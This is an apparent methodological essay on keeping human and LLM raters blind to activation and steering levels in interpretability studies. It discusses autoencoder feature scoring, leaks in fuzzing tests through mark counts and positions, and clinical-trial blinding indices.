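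Hiding the activation levels stops raters from using them to make their predictions, but it doesn't make the accuracy of those predictions a good measure of what the model has learned. As a control, Bricken and colleagues shuffled the language model's weights, which destroys what it has learned, and trained an autoencoder on the result. In the automated test, features from the shuffled model had a higher median score than features from the original. Many of them fired on a single token, such as "span" or "file", and once an explanation names the token, the activations are easy to predict. The manual scores favoured the original model's features, partly because the rubric also gave points for the tokens a feature promoted.

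### The Golden Gate Bridge from 0 to 3

Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to a much larger model, Claude 3 Sonnet, and used Claude 3 Opus as the judge. They chose four features with straightforward interpretations: the Golden Gate Bridge, brain sciences, tourist attractions and transit infrastructure. For each feature, Opus scored roughly 1,000 activations from 0 to 3:

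| Score | How the feature's description relates to the passage |
|---|---|
| 0 | It is irrelevant to the whole passage |
| 1 | It is vaguely related, or related to something away from the highlighted text |
| 2 | It is loosely related to the highlighted text, or related to the words around it |
| 3 | It cleanly identifies the highlighted text |

This rubric takes into account where the feature fired. A passage that mentions the bridge in its opening sentence scores 1, not 3, if the highlighted word comes much later and is unrelated to the bridge. The definitions don't mention how strongly the feature fired, so a judge could apply them even if every highlight were the same colour.

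Templeton and colleagues plotted the scores against the activation level. Opus rated passages with strong activations as highly consistent with the descriptions, and the scores fell as the activations weakened. The Golden Gate Bridge feature, for instance, fired weakly on other San Francisco landmarks. In describing the scoring, the researchers don't say whether the highlighting given to Opus also showed activation strength. The highlighting in their figures does, with orange for the strongest activations and white for none. If Opus received similar highlighting, its ratings weren't blind to the activation level.

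They offer several explanations for the decline. The model may use a weak activation to express doubt about whether the concept is present, or the feature may respond most to central examples and less to related ones. The autoencoder may separate concepts imperfectly, other features may interfere, or the description may be slightly off. The decline could also occur because the judge knew the activation levels, which would matter most at the bottom of the range. For example, weak activations of the transit feature include mechanical instructions about which through-holes to use for certain parts. Opus could reasonably rate that text 0, or rate it 1 because a hole through a part is a little like a tunnel. Seeing the activation level could determine which score it gives.

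Knowing the activation level could bias ratings of strong activations much less than ratings of weak ones. The strongest activations of the Golden Gate Bridge feature are essentially all references to the bridge, and a judge would give them a 3 with or without the level. Knowing the levels could therefore have made specificity appear to fall too steeply as activation weakens, but it could hardly have produced the high scores for strong activations.

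These four features are easy cases, and Templeton and colleagues caution that they don't represent the rest. Vaguer concepts have more borderline passages. For example, Templeton and colleagues also list one feature that responds to obviously exaggerated product descriptions and another that responds to insincere or sarcastic praise. A judge would often have to decide which of the two a passage belonged to, and whether either counted as flattery.

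### Showing the level on purpose

Some studies show the judge the activation values. In *Llama Scope* (2024), which presents sparse autoencoders for Llama-3.1-8B, the judge's prompt lists every token of a sentence with its activation value. In one example, a sentence about students repairing aircraft instruments, "war" has a value of 3.1 and every other token has zero. The judge is told that higher values mean a stronger connection and is asked to score, from 1 to 5, how consistently the feature responds to one pattern. A score of 5 means that no examples deviate, and 4 means that one or two do.

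The values show the judge where the feature fired, but a plain mark would do the same. Seeing the values can also lead the judge to overlook exceptions. If nine examples about war have values around 8 and a tenth, about cooking, has 0.4, the judge may decide that the tenth hardly counts. Since the judge gives one score for the whole feature, this bias can't create a trend from weak to strong activations. But it could distort a comparison between two autoencoders if one produced more weak, off-topic activations.

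*ICA Lens* (2026) has a better reason to show human annotators the activation level, because they need to know at least its sign. It finds directions by independent component analysis, a statistical method for splitting a signal into separate sources, which doesn't require training an autoencoder. Each direction has a positive and a negative side, which can respond to different things and receive separate labels. The annotator sees the target token, the signed activation level and the surrounding text, then proposes a label and tests it. If the label depends on context, the annotator removes the preceding text piece by piece and checks whether the direction stays active.

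An annotator could not label a feature this way without knowing the activation levels, and there is little reason to try, because the label is not a score to be compared with those levels. It would be a problem if the same person then rated how well the label fitted strong and weak activations. The procedure does have a gap, because the annotator examines middle-range, near-zero and opposite-sign examples only when the pattern is ambiguous. A wrong label that looks obviously right would escape this check, just as scientists in the laboratories Nuzzo described gave expected results little scrutiny. Requiring the check for every label would prevent this.

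### Hiding whatever the study compares

Many recent studies hide something other than the activation level, and whether that is enough depends on the comparison they make. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) studied how features change during a language model's training. For each feature, it calculated a number from 0 to 1 that shows whether the feature matters more to an earlier or a later snapshot of the model. The annotators, who were also the authors, did not see this number when they described each feature and rated from 0 to 1 how coherent its examples were and how complex its behaviour was.

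Features from the earliest snapshots tended to detect fragments such as "-ese" at the end of a word, while those from somewhat later snapshots detected broader categories such as irregular plurals. An annotator who knew that a feature came from a later snapshot might have described it more abstractly, so it was right to hide the snapshot number.

*From Input to Output* compares people's ratings with the scores of an automated system. The system explains how the text that activates a feature relates to the text the feature promotes, as when a feature fires on "kitten" and makes "cute" more likely. Two annotators gave ratings without seeing the system's scores, and their ratings correlated with those scores at 0.81 and 0.78. The researchers also had a second model, GPT-5.6-Sol, rescore the explanations from the same evidence, without the first model's scores or reasons. The two models agreed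 on whether an explanation passed or failed in 80% of cases. If GPT-5.6-Sol had been given the original scores, anchoring could have raised that figure.

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, compared four models that explain the parts of small neural networks. They hid which model had written each explanation and randomised the order. Two people scored 68 explanations as incorrect, partly correct or correct, with high agreement (Cohen's kappa 0.83). However, these networks implement known programs, so there was a correct answer for each part. Raters who judge a feature in an ordinary language model have no such answer, and agreement this high would be surprising.

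Cardoso, Oliveira and Martins (2025) compared human ratings with activation levels in *ADAPT*, which tested algorithms that search for a short text that activates a feature as strongly as possible. Three raters, one of them an author, judged the results for 60 features. For each feature, they saw an explanation, the natural passages that activated it most, and three generated texts in random order, one from each algorithm. They scored how clearly each generated text showed the feature's pattern, from 1 to 5. For one algorithm, the correlation between these scores and the activation level was 0.645.

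The random order helps hide which algorithm produced a text, but Cardoso and colleagues don't mention in their account of the ratings whether they also hid the activation values. If the raters saw them, bias could explain part of the correlation. It is unlikely to explain most of it, since a bias of the average size found in medical trials would produce a correlation of only about 0.1. The result is therefore fairly good evidence that strongly activating texts are easier to recognise, though the exact size of the effect is less certain.

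### Asking about the concept instead of the feature

If someone has already named a feature, the raters don't need to know that it exists. Oikarinen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Crowd-Sourced Evaluation of Neuron Explanations*, did this for vision models. Earlier crowd studies had shown people the images that activated a neuron most and asked how well a description fitted them. As Oikarinen and colleagues point out, such ratings can't show whether the description also fits weaker activations, or whether other images that match it activate the neuron. They instead asked people whether a concept, such as a lizard, was present in an image, and compared the answers with the activations:

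$$\rho = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \frac{(a_i - \mu_a)(c_i - \mu_c)}{\sigma_a \sigma_c}$$

Here $a_i$ is the neuron's activation on image $i$, and $c_i$ records whether the concept is present. The other symbols are the means and standard deviations of these two quantities over all $N$ images. Deciding whether a picture contains a lizard requires no information about the neuron.

Most concepts are rare, and the raters were wrong about 13% of the time. If one image in 1,000 contains a lizard, that error rate produces about 130 false reports and at most one true one. Labelling every image is also expensive. Oikarinen and colleagues therefore chose images on which the neuron's activation and a computer's guess about the concept were both far from average, then weighted each image to correct for how likely they were to choose it. They also combined several people's answers using Bayes' rule to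 account for the error rate. Together, the two methods reduced the estimated cost of their study from $108,000 to $720.

Taking every item above some activation level is simpler, but Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* that when strong activations are rare, such a sample tends to consist largely of items just above the cut-off. A small change in the cut-off can then replace many of these items and make the feature appear to mean something else. Bricken and colleagues avoided this by sampling evenly from activation intervals, which gives the strongest items the same share of the sample as the weaker ones.

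For a flattery feature, the equivalent of the lizard question would be whether a sentence contains flattery. Raters could answer it for single sentences without highlighting, so they wouldn't even know where the feature fired. This method only works if somebody has already proposed "flattery" as the label. A sentence can also contain flattery in one place while the feature fires in another, though this should be uncommon in short sentences.

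The automated part of *From Input to Output* avoids rating passages altogether. Given a proposed label, a language model writes prompts that should activate the feature and others that are close in meaning but should not. Only then does a program measure the activations. If $A$ is the share of matching prompts that activate the feature and $B$ is the share of near misses that don't, the score is

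$$\frac{2AB}{A+B}.$$

Suppose the feature activates on every flattering prompt and on half of the prompts that contain sincere thanks. Then $A$ is 1, $B$ is 0.5 and the score is 0.67. The label "flattery" scores lower because it is too narrow, and a rater's opinion of a borderline passage can't raise the score. But the test covers only prompts that a person or model comes up with. Few people testing a transit feature would think of instructions about through-holes, so someone still has to read a feature's weak activations to find out what they have in common.

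## How raters can infer a hidden activation level

Even if the steering strength is deleted from a rater's file, the rater may still be able to infer it from the reply. If a reply repeats the word "wonderful" forty times, anyone who knows about steering will suspect strong steering. Vo and colleagues conceded this limit in their keyword audit, and it applies to every blinded file.

Journals have the same problem when they hide authors' names from reviewers. In *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026), people and a language model, Qwen2.5-72B, tried to identify who wrote scientific texts that followed the usual anonymity rules. People's first guess was right in 11% of cases and the model's in 42%. Guessing a steering strength is a different task, but the result suggests that an LLM judge might detect clues that are too subtle for a human rater.

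Raters can infer the activation level from the text itself, because steering can garble or lengthen it. They can also infer it from how a researcher cuts, marks and arranges the text.

### Broken text

A small steering push shifts the model's word choice, while a large one moves the activations far from their usual values. At the highest strength in Vo and colleagues' main results, the push was 93% as large as the activations at the steered layer.

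In *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026), some strongly steered models repeated themselves, as in "contentment contentment", while others became incoherent and Qwen2.5 produced stray Chinese. Automatic checks often rely on perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. The incoherent text had perplexities above 1,800, but the repetitive text scored low because each next word was easy to predict. Raters would therefore still see the repetitive replies after a filter removed high-perplexity text.

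Reply length can also reveal the steering strength. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) compared three steering methods. When the target was compassion, one method lengthened replies from about 360 tokens to about 1,000 at high strengths, while the other two kept them at or below the usual length. In Vo and colleagues' experiment, the strongest steering shortened the text to about 81% of its usual length with one direction and 55% with another. A rater can't know in advance whether longer or shorter replies were steered more strongly, but could learn this from a few obvious cases.

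How often steering breaks the text depends on the direction as well as the strength. Vo and colleagues used a simple rule to detect broken text in outputs steered at equal strength in different directions. The rule flagged 80.2% of outputs for a direction built from owl prompts, 17.0% for one built by contrasting owls with dolphins, and 16.2% for the dolphin decoy. A blinded rater comparing these directions could often recognise the owl-prompt direction from the broken text alone.

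Damage to the text can lower a score as well as raise it. At the highest strength, only 14% of the replies steered with the owl-prompt direction mentioned an owl, because the text was often too degraded to include the word. A rater scoring flattery might give a garbled reply a high score because it looks strongly steered, or a low one because it contains no recognisable compliment.

Raters can even get clues to the sign of the steering from a reply's coherence. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that coherence collapses at smaller strengths, and more steeply, when researchers steer a model towards an extreme persona than when they steer it towards neutral behaviour. If a study uses strengths of −2, 0 and +2, and +2 steers towards the persona, a garbled reply is therefore more likely to come from +2 than from −2.

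### Forty-eight answers to one prompt

Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*, collected more than 7,000 ratings from 190 people to find out whether readers notice emotional steering. They pushed a version of Llama 3 towards anger, disgust, fear, joy, sadness or surprise at eight strengths from 0 to 0.35. Higher strengths had often produced badly degraded text in earlier trials, so they left those out. Participants rated each text from 0 to 7 for all six emotions and for comprehensibility. These are the average ratings for two of the emotions:

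| Strength | Disgust in texts steered towards disgust | Their comprehensibility | Fear in texts steered towards fear | Their comprehensibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.75 | 5.83 | 0.85 | 5.79 |
| 0.10 | 1.32 | 5.87 | 2.29 | 5.84 |
| 0.15 | 1.98 | 5.70 | 2.17 | 5.69 |
| 0.20 | 3.21 | 4.97 | 2.53 | 5.43 |
| 0.25 | 4.54 | 4.66 | 4.03 | 5.22 |
| 0.30 | 4.60 | 3.47 | 4.50 | 4.90 |
| 0.35 | 4.86 | 2.77 | 4.80 | 4.11 |

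Comprehensibility hardly changed up to a strength of about 0.15 and then fell, most steeply for disgust and surprise and only slightly for joy and sadness. Above 0.15, raters could therefore use poor comprehensibility as a clue to the strength for most of the emotions.

The participants had little information to help them use that clue. Diallo and colleagues told them the study was about how people perceive emotions in written texts. The researchers also explained its structure, the screening test and the risk of discomfort, but they don't mention steering or its strengths in their account of the briefing. Because everyone rated all six emotions, the form didn't reveal which one the researchers had targeted.

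The arrangement of the texts also provided clues to the activation level. Each participant read 48 answers to one prompt in random order, and six were identical copies of the unsteered answer. For a prompt about family life in the 1980s, the unsteered answer opens with neon clothing, big hair and radical music. An answer steered towards sadness opens with the same clothing and hair before turning to "a quiet struggle". A participant who noticed the repeated answer could recognise it as the standard version and see how far the others departed from it.

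The surprise ratings suggest that participants didn't simply treat bad writing as a sign of strong emotion. Texts steered towards surprise became much harder to understand, but their average surprise rating fell from 1.47 to 1.18. A participant who suspected strong steering would still have had to work out which of the six emotions to rate higher. Subtler effects remain possible for disgust or fear, where the text suggested which emotion that was.

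Raters who know a study's design can infer more from a loss of fluency. In *Psychological Steering in LLMs* (2025), five of the researchers compared pairs of outputs, including pairs steered at different intensities, and chose which expressed the target emotion more strongly. They expected the higher intensity to win more often. A rater who expects this and knows the target emotion has a reason to guess that the less fluent output is the one steered at the higher intensity. The researchers also asked about fluency separately, which at least let raters record that impression elsewhere.

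### How much a cue can give away

A researcher can calculate how well anyone could guess the hidden condition from a particular cue. Suppose a rater has to decide whether each reply came from strong steering, using only some cue such as whether the text is broken. Let $p(c)$ be the share of strongly steered replies in which the cue has the value $c$, and $q(c)$ the share among the other replies. The total variation distance between the two distributions is

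$$\mathrm{TV} = \frac{1}{2}\sum_c |p(c) - q(c)|$$

and the best possible accuracy is

$$\frac{1}{2}(1 + \mathrm{TV}).$$

Accuracy here means balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on the two groups. A rater who makes the same guess every time therefore scores only 50%.

If the text is broken in 80% of the strongly steered replies and in 2% of the others, then it is intact in 20% and 98%. The distance is

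$$\frac{1}{2}(|0.80 - 0.02| + |0.20 - 0.98|) = 0.78$$

and the best accuracy is 89%. The rule that achieves it is the obvious one of guessing "strong" whenever the text is broken, which is right for 80% of one group and 98% of the other. If the cue has the same distribution in both groups, the distance is zero and no rule can beat a coin toss.

Given Vo and colleagues' rates, the formula implies that a rater could use broken text to tell the owl-prompt direction from the owl-dolphin contrast with at most 82% accuracy, and the contrast from the decoy with at most 50.4%. Diallo and colleagues' averages and standard deviations allow a rougher calculation. If comprehensibility ratings are approximately normally distributed, a single cut-off applied to one rating would separate text steered towards disgust at 0.35 from unsteered text about 79% of the time, and text steered at 0.15 from unsteered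 text about 53% of the time.

The distance also limits how much bias can get past the blinding. Suppose raters who knew the condition would add $d$ points to every strongly steered reply. Raters who have to guess add those points only to replies that they take to be strongly steered, including some that aren't. The false difference between the groups is then

$$d \times \big(P(\text{guess strong} \mid \text{strong}) - P(\text{guess strong} \mid \text{other})\big) \le d \times \mathrm{TV}.$$

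With a distance of 0.78, up to 78% of the original bias could remain after the researcher removes every label. The largest of the borrowed estimates given earlier was a bias of 1.6 points between levels 0 and 6, so as much as 1.25 points could remain. If the text were broken in 5% of strong replies and 2% of the others, at most 0.05 points would remain. The real bias should usually be smaller than these limits, because a rater who is unsure of the level will probably adjust a score less than a rater who has been told it. But the calculation covers one cue at a time, and a rater can combine broken text with length and other clues.

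Raters can infer the activation level from the behaviour they are rating. A rater who reads a gushing reply, concludes that the flattery feature was strong and adds a point for that reason has counted the same evidence twice. No formatting can prevent this. If the rater guesses only from the flattery, the error can exaggerate a real relationship between activation level and flattery but can't create one. Guessing from broken text could create a false one, because broken text can vary with steering strength even when flattery does not.

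### Counting marks instead of reading

The way researchers prepare passages can reveal the activation level even when the text is ordinary and not garbled by steering. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, studied this in automated tests of feature explanations (this is not the Chen who worked on persona vectors). In a fuzzing test, an LLM scorer receives an explanation of a feature and passages with some tokens marked. According to *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026), the tokens are marked with double angle brackets, and the scorer decides whether they fit the explanation. The hidden information is whether the feature was active on those tokens, which is the coarsest measure of activation level.

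Chen's main data were 1,001 stored fuzzing runs for 500 randomly chosen GPT-2 features on Neuronpedia, a website that hosts features and their explanations. A typical run has 20 passages on which the feature was active and five on which it wasn't. In each active passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the passage's maximum. In each inactive passage, it marks tokens at pseudo-random positions. The number it marks is the average number of tokens with any activation per active passage, rounded up.

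More tokens have some activation than reach 30% of the maximum, so the inactive passages get more marks, an average of 3.6 compared with 1.9 for the active passages. In one run, every active passage has one mark and every inactive passage has two. Anyone who noticed this could classify all 25 passages just by counting the marks.

Chen tested rules that use only the marks. The main rule labels a passage "active" unless it has exactly the number of marks that the software gives to inactive passages. Chen supplied that number, which the software calculates from activations that a scorer never sees. Another rule doesn't need that number. It finds the largest number of marks on any passage in the run and labels every passage with fewer marks "active". A third rule uses one passage at a time and labels it "active" if its marks form an unbroken stretch. The table gives the balanced accuracy of each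 rule and of the LLM scorers, which had the explanation and the text.

| Rule or scorer | 500 GPT-2 features | 500 further GPT-2 features | 27 runs on Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts marks, told the number on inactive passages | 0.969 | 0.959 | 0.981 |
| Counts marks, not told the number | 0.905 | 0.902 | 0.837 |
| Checks for one unbroken stretch | 0.924 | 0.913 | 0.730 |
| LLM scorers | 0.838 | 0.844 | 0.794 |

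Chen found the two rules that don't use the number after looking at the first set of features, which could have made them look better than they are. The second set is a fairer test because Chen finalized both rules and the analysis before running it, and both rules still beat the LLM scorers. For Gemma, there is too little data to tell whether counting without the number beats the LLM scorers, and the stretch rule does worse than they do.

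A guesser also has to know whether a cue indicates an active or an inactive passage. Another plausible rule is to guess "inactive" for passages with the run's most common number of marks. Its accuracy on the first set was 0.173, far below chance, because most passages in a run are active and the most common number is usually theirs. Reversing every guess would have given 0.827.

Raters can also use the position of the marks to infer whether a passage is active. The software cuts each active passage to 17 tokens around its strongest activation, which puts the peak on the ninth token in 91.3% of cases. A rule that answers "active" whenever the ninth token is marked has an accuracy of 0.979. Part of that accuracy comes from a fixed random seed, which repeatedly marks inactive passages at the same positions. With truly random positions, the rule's expected accuracy is 0.880, which isn't clearly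 better than that of the LLM scorers.

The stored runs don't record which tokens were marked, so Chen reconstructed the marks from the software's code. The code reproduced the stored order of the passages in all 2,030 runs Chen checked, which is good evidence that the reconstruction is right. It isn't certain which version of the code Neuronpedia used.

The problem persists in the current version of delphi, a widely used program for these tests. It no longer centres passages by default, but it always marks the same position in the inactive ones, and a rule that checks this position reaches 0.978. *DECODE* (2026), published in November, also compares correctly marked active tokens with randomly marked inactive ones. Random marks are harmless only if their number and spacing match those in the active passages.

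### A leak that one scorer ignored

If a rule beats the LLM scorers, the passages contain a leak, but the scorers may not have used it. For example, data released by OpenAI lists the five passages with the strongest activations first for each of 400 neurons that Chen sampled. Predicting high activation for those five and none for the rest gives an average correlation of 0.227 with the true activations, compared with 0.160 for GPT-4's predictions. But GPT-4 never saw the order of the passages in the file, so it can't have benefited from it.

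The fuzzing scorers saw the marks, but usually in only five passages at a time. A rule that compares all 25 passages in a run therefore uses information that the scorer lacked in any single call. The stretch rule works on a single passage, so a scorer could have used it.

To test whether scorers relied on the marks, Chen gave each inactive passage the marks of an active passage of the same length and had models score both versions. The main counting rule's score fell from 0.969 to 0.499, so counting marks no longer distinguished active passages from inactive ones. The accuracy of Llama 3.1 70B, one of the original scorers, changed by −0.001 (95% interval −0.005 to 0.003), so it evidently hadn't relied on the marks. The accuracy of Gemma 3 27B, which replaced a retired model, rose by 0.028, but the software couldn't read the answers from a quarter of its calls.

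Another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, may have used the position of the marks. It accepted active passages 24 percentage points less often when the central token was unmarked. The difference for Llama was four points and could easily be zero. Reliance on the central mark is a plausible explanation for Gemini's result, because if passages with an off-centre peak were harder to judge, Llama should have been affected too. Neither model accepted active passages less often when they had the same number of marks as inactive ones.

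Chen also tested whether the leaks change which features look best. For 49 features, the rankings from stored passages and from newly cut ones had a correlation of 0.73, and the result didn't meet the criterion for harm that Chen had set in advance. When Chen planted a position cue, the criterion was never met in 200 trials at any setting, but the cue had hardly changed the ranking. It therefore remains unknown whether the test would detect a real change.

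In a comparison of two autoencoders of different sizes, matching the marks changed the gap between their scores by only 0.004. The published gap was 0.03, but Chen's local run of Llama didn't reproduce it even with the original marks. Chen's results therefore neither show that published rankings are wrong nor strongly support them. They do show that a score of 0.84 is little evidence of an explanation's quality when a rule that ignores the explanation can score higher.

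The marked word can reveal the level even when the layout does not. *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations* (2025) divided passages into ten groups by activation strength and tested whether a small model could tell the groups apart by comparing passages. The model did little better than chance except on the strongest group. The paper suggests that the active words carry most of the information about strength and that the surrounding text is similar in every group. A rater who sees "flawless" marked in one passage and "thanks" in another may guess which activation was stronger. Hiding the words would remove this clue but make the rating impossible.

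### Repairing the layout

Matching the marks removes a clue and takes little extra work. The researcher has to rebuild the passages and score them again, but the rater's task stays the same and takes no longer. The positions of the marks have to match as well as their number, or the central token could still reveal the activation level.

Random cropping takes more work. Chen cut 64-token passages so that the peak activation was equally likely to fall at any position. Predicting activation at the centre then gave a correlation of 0.003 with the true activations, compared with 0.732 for the stored passages. Chen's first attempt failed because it drew each position from the range that each document allowed, which put too many peaks near the ends.

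The researcher also has to include the token that marks the start of a text when measuring the activations. When Chen left it out for the short stored passages, the recomputed activations had a median correlation of 0.08 with the stored values, compared with 0.98 when it was included. Joining several short passages is easier but only moves the peaks to predictable new places.

Longer passages may lower the scores for reasons unrelated to leaks. Jev, a commercial model that chooses among fixed answers, had an average correlation of 0.478 with the true activations on the stored passages and 0.331 on the new ones. When Chen varied length and centring separately, length accounted for the drop and centring did not, though the drop could be mistaken for the effect of removing a leak. Scores from before and after such a change in passages are therefore hard to compare. On the new passages, Jev's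 correlation fell to 0.013 when it received explanations of the wrong features, so its score there depended on the explanation.

Chen recommends reporting, beside every score, how well the best rule that ignores the explanation does. A steering study could do the same by having a program guess the steering strength from length, repetition and punctuation before any rater sees the outputs. An accuracy near 50% would suggest that those clues reveal little about the strength, while 89% would be a reason to change the materials before rating begins.

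Mixing the conditions together also keeps raters from inferring a reply's condition from its batch. *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026) gave annotators pairs of sentences and asked which one claimed more than the evidence allowed. Annotators who knew a pair was a control could have worked out the right answer from that alone, so the researchers put treatment and control pairs in one stream. In a steering study, a separate batch of unsteered replies would give raters a similar hint.

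### Making strong and weak steering look alike

The researcher can also have the rater score replies steered in a random direction at equal strength. Some of these will be broken too, so broken text no longer proves that the researcher pushed the model towards flattery. But Vo and colleagues' directions broke very different amounts of text at equal strength, so matching the strength may not be enough. The researcher can measure the share of broken replies in each condition and, if necessary, add a control that breaks about as many as the flattery direction does.

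Random directions can also change the behaviour itself. In *As a Language Model* (2026), a random direction had little effect on two models but reduced a third model's disclaimers by 25 percentage points. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered a model towards and away from social events in stories. A random direction lowered the measure by about 7 or 8 points at the two highest strengths, though the intended directions moved it by 18 to 34 points relative to the random one.

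One random direction is therefore a weak control. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) used six. At one strength, the measure of deception by omission was 49.7 without steering and ranged from 40.2 to 63.8 with the random directions. A researcher who tested only one of them might have concluded that strong steering in any direction reduces deception, or that it increases deception. Six controls show the range, but they require six more sets of replies and ratings.

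Limiting steering strength to the range where the text stays coherent removes the leak more directly. Steering doesn't have to damage the text much. In *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026), an LLM judge told to ignore content rated unsteered text 4.16 out of 5 for fluency on average and steered text about 4.0. The safe range differs between directions, though. *Steering at the Source* reports that standard tests of knowledge and fluency don't predict when coherence will collapse, so somebody needs to read a sample at each strength.

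The drawback of weaker steering is a smaller effect. In Diallo and colleagues' data, steering towards disgust raised the disgust rating by 1.23 points at a strength of 0.15 and by 4.11 at 0.35. If ratings vary equally at both strengths, detecting the smaller effect as reliably takes about 11 times as many ratings. *A Coin Flip Per Token* (2026) offers a possible compromise by steering only a random share of the tokens. Perplexity and repetition fall as that share gets smaller, but the steering on each chosen token generally has to be stronger to have the same effect.

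Scoring coherence separately from flattery shows how much broken text there is at each strength, though it doesn't hide that text from raters. It also gives raters somewhere other than the flattery score to record bad writing. In *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026), a judge decides separately whether an output expresses the target and whether it is readable, and the output counts as a success only if both are true. That rule suits a test of whether steering is useful, but a study of how flattery changes with activation level should keep the two scores separate, because combining them could make flattery appear to fall when only readability did. Different raters should score coherence, since asking the flattery raters about broken text would draw their attention to a clue about the activation level.

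Comparing flattery only among readable replies has the same problem as scoring only the valid outputs in *RAPTOR*. The replies that stay readable under strong steering may be the ones it changed least, which would make the effect look too small. Reporting the slope for all replies beside the slope for readable replies shows how much the conclusion depends on the unreadable ones.

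## Testing whether the raters stayed blind

Researchers can check whether raters worked out the steering strength by asking them. In a guess test, each rater goes back through the replies after scoring them all and guesses how strongly the researcher steered each one, or answers "don't know". The guesses must come last because a rater who expects the question after each reply will start looking for signs of steering in the next one.

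### Right guesses minus wrong ones

Suppose a rater has scored 120 replies, half of them strongly steered and half unsteered, and now guesses which are which. On the 60 strongly steered replies, the rater is right 36 times, wrong 18 times and answers "don't know" 6 times. Bang's blinding index for this condition is

$$\frac{\text{correct} - \text{wrong}}{\text{all answers}} = \frac{36 - 18}{60} = 0.30.$$

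A rater would get this result by recognising 18 of the replies, tossing a coin for 36 and getting half of them right, and making no guess on the other six. An index of 1 means every guess was right, −1 means every guess was wrong, and a value near 0 means right and wrong guesses balance, as they would for a rater who had no idea.

Muñoz Laguna, Kolahi and Bang (2025), in *Unmasking three blinding indices for randomized controlled trials*, list two common cut-offs for successful blinding, 0.2 and 0.3, but call them ad hoc and warn against relying on them. The index in the example is exactly 0.3, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0.07 to 0.53, so the rater's true value could plausibly be above or below either cut-off. The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the 60 guesses as independent. Patients in a clinical trial each guess once, but a rater who has noticed a clue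 can use it on many replies.

The index for one condition can also mislead, because a rater who thinks nearly everything was steered will be right about most of the steered replies. In an acupuncture trial that Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reanalysed, all 42 patients who received real acupuncture guessed correctly, which gives an index of 1. But 19 of the 21 patients given a sham treatment also believed it was real, which gives an index of −0.81. A patient's guess was therefore very little help in working out which treatment they had received.

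The researcher therefore needs the rater's guesses about the unsteered replies too. James's index, an older measure, combines both conditions into one number. With two conditions and the usual weights, it simplifies to

$$J = D + (1 - D)\,\frac{W}{2W_E}$$

where $D$ is the share of "don't know" answers, $W$ is the share of the remaining guesses that are wrong, and $W_E$ is the share that would be wrong if the guesses had nothing to do with the condition. It runs from 0, when every guess is right, to 1, and random guessing without any "don't know" answers gives 0.5.

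Petroff, Bacak and colleagues (2024) propose a simpler measure in *A simple blinding index for randomized controlled trials*. It is the share of replies in one condition that the rater assigns to that condition, minus the share of replies in the other condition that the rater assigns to the first. Any "don't know" answers count as half a guess for each condition. The table shows all three measures for two raters who gave the same answers about the steered replies.

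| Answers about the 60 unsteered replies | Bang, steered | Bang, unsteered | James | Petroff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18 "strong", 36 "none", 6 "don't know" | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 36 "strong", 18 "none", 6 "don't know" | 0.30 | −0.30 | 0.55 | 0 |

The rater in the top row can partly tell the conditions apart, while the rater in the bottom row calls most replies strongly steered regardless of condition.

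James's index is a poor choice for rated text for two reasons. It reaches 1, its value for perfect blinding, when every guess is wrong, but a rater who gets every guess wrong can separate steered from unsteered replies perfectly and has only swapped the labels, perhaps by assuming that steering makes replies shorter when it makes them longer. The index also counts "don't know" answers heavily towards blinding. In an example from Petroff and colleagues, 15 of 100 people in each group guess correctly and the other 85 say they don't know, yet the index is 0.85.

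How often people say "don't know" depends partly on who is asking. In a heart trial that some of Petroff's colleagues were running, 29% of patients gave that answer at one site and 72% at another. Petroff and colleagues would remove the option, though they accept that some people will then leave the question blank. A compromise is to allow "don't know" and then ask for a best guess, as a 1994 statin trial in Muñoz Laguna and colleagues' tutorial did. Of the undecided patients who then guessed, 48% of those on the statin and 44% of those on the placebo guessed the statin, so they don't seem to have known which one they were taking.

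### Guessing one of several levels

With steering strengths of 0, 2, 4 and 6, mistaking a 6 for a 4 is a smaller error than mistaking it for a 0, but Bang's index would count both as wrong. The rank correlation between guessed and true levels takes the size of the error into account. It is 1 if the guesses put the replies in the right order, near 0 if they are unrelated to the true levels, and −1 if they reverse the order. The correlation leaves out "don't know" answers, so the researcher should report separately how many there were.

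A single correlation can hide where the leak is. Muñoz Laguna and colleagues reprint the guesses of staff in a 1984 trial of disulfiram, a drug for alcoholism, which compared two doses with a vitamin:

| What the patient received | Guessed vitamin | Guessed 1 mg | Guessed 250 mg | Don't know |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vitamin | 64 | 22 | 36 | 52 |
| Disulfiram, 1 mg | 30 | 41 | 66 | 44 |
| Disulfiram, 250 mg | 24 | 27 | 72 | 51 |

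Across all 382 guesses, these counts give a rank correlation of 0.28. For the two disulfiram doses alone, it is only 0.09, even though one was 250 times the other. The staff could partly tell the drug from the vitamin but could hardly tell how much of the drug a patient was taking. Raters might likewise recognise steered text without distinguishing strength 2 from strength 4, or notice nothing until the text breaks at strength 6. The full table of guesses shows which happened.

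### Asking a fresh copy of the judge

An LLM judge can also take a guess test, but the question should go to a fresh instance that receives the same blinded file. An instance that has just scored a reply still has the score in its context and may base its guess on it. The fresh instance also needs to be given the possible answers, since no rater could guess a strength of 6 without knowing the scale.

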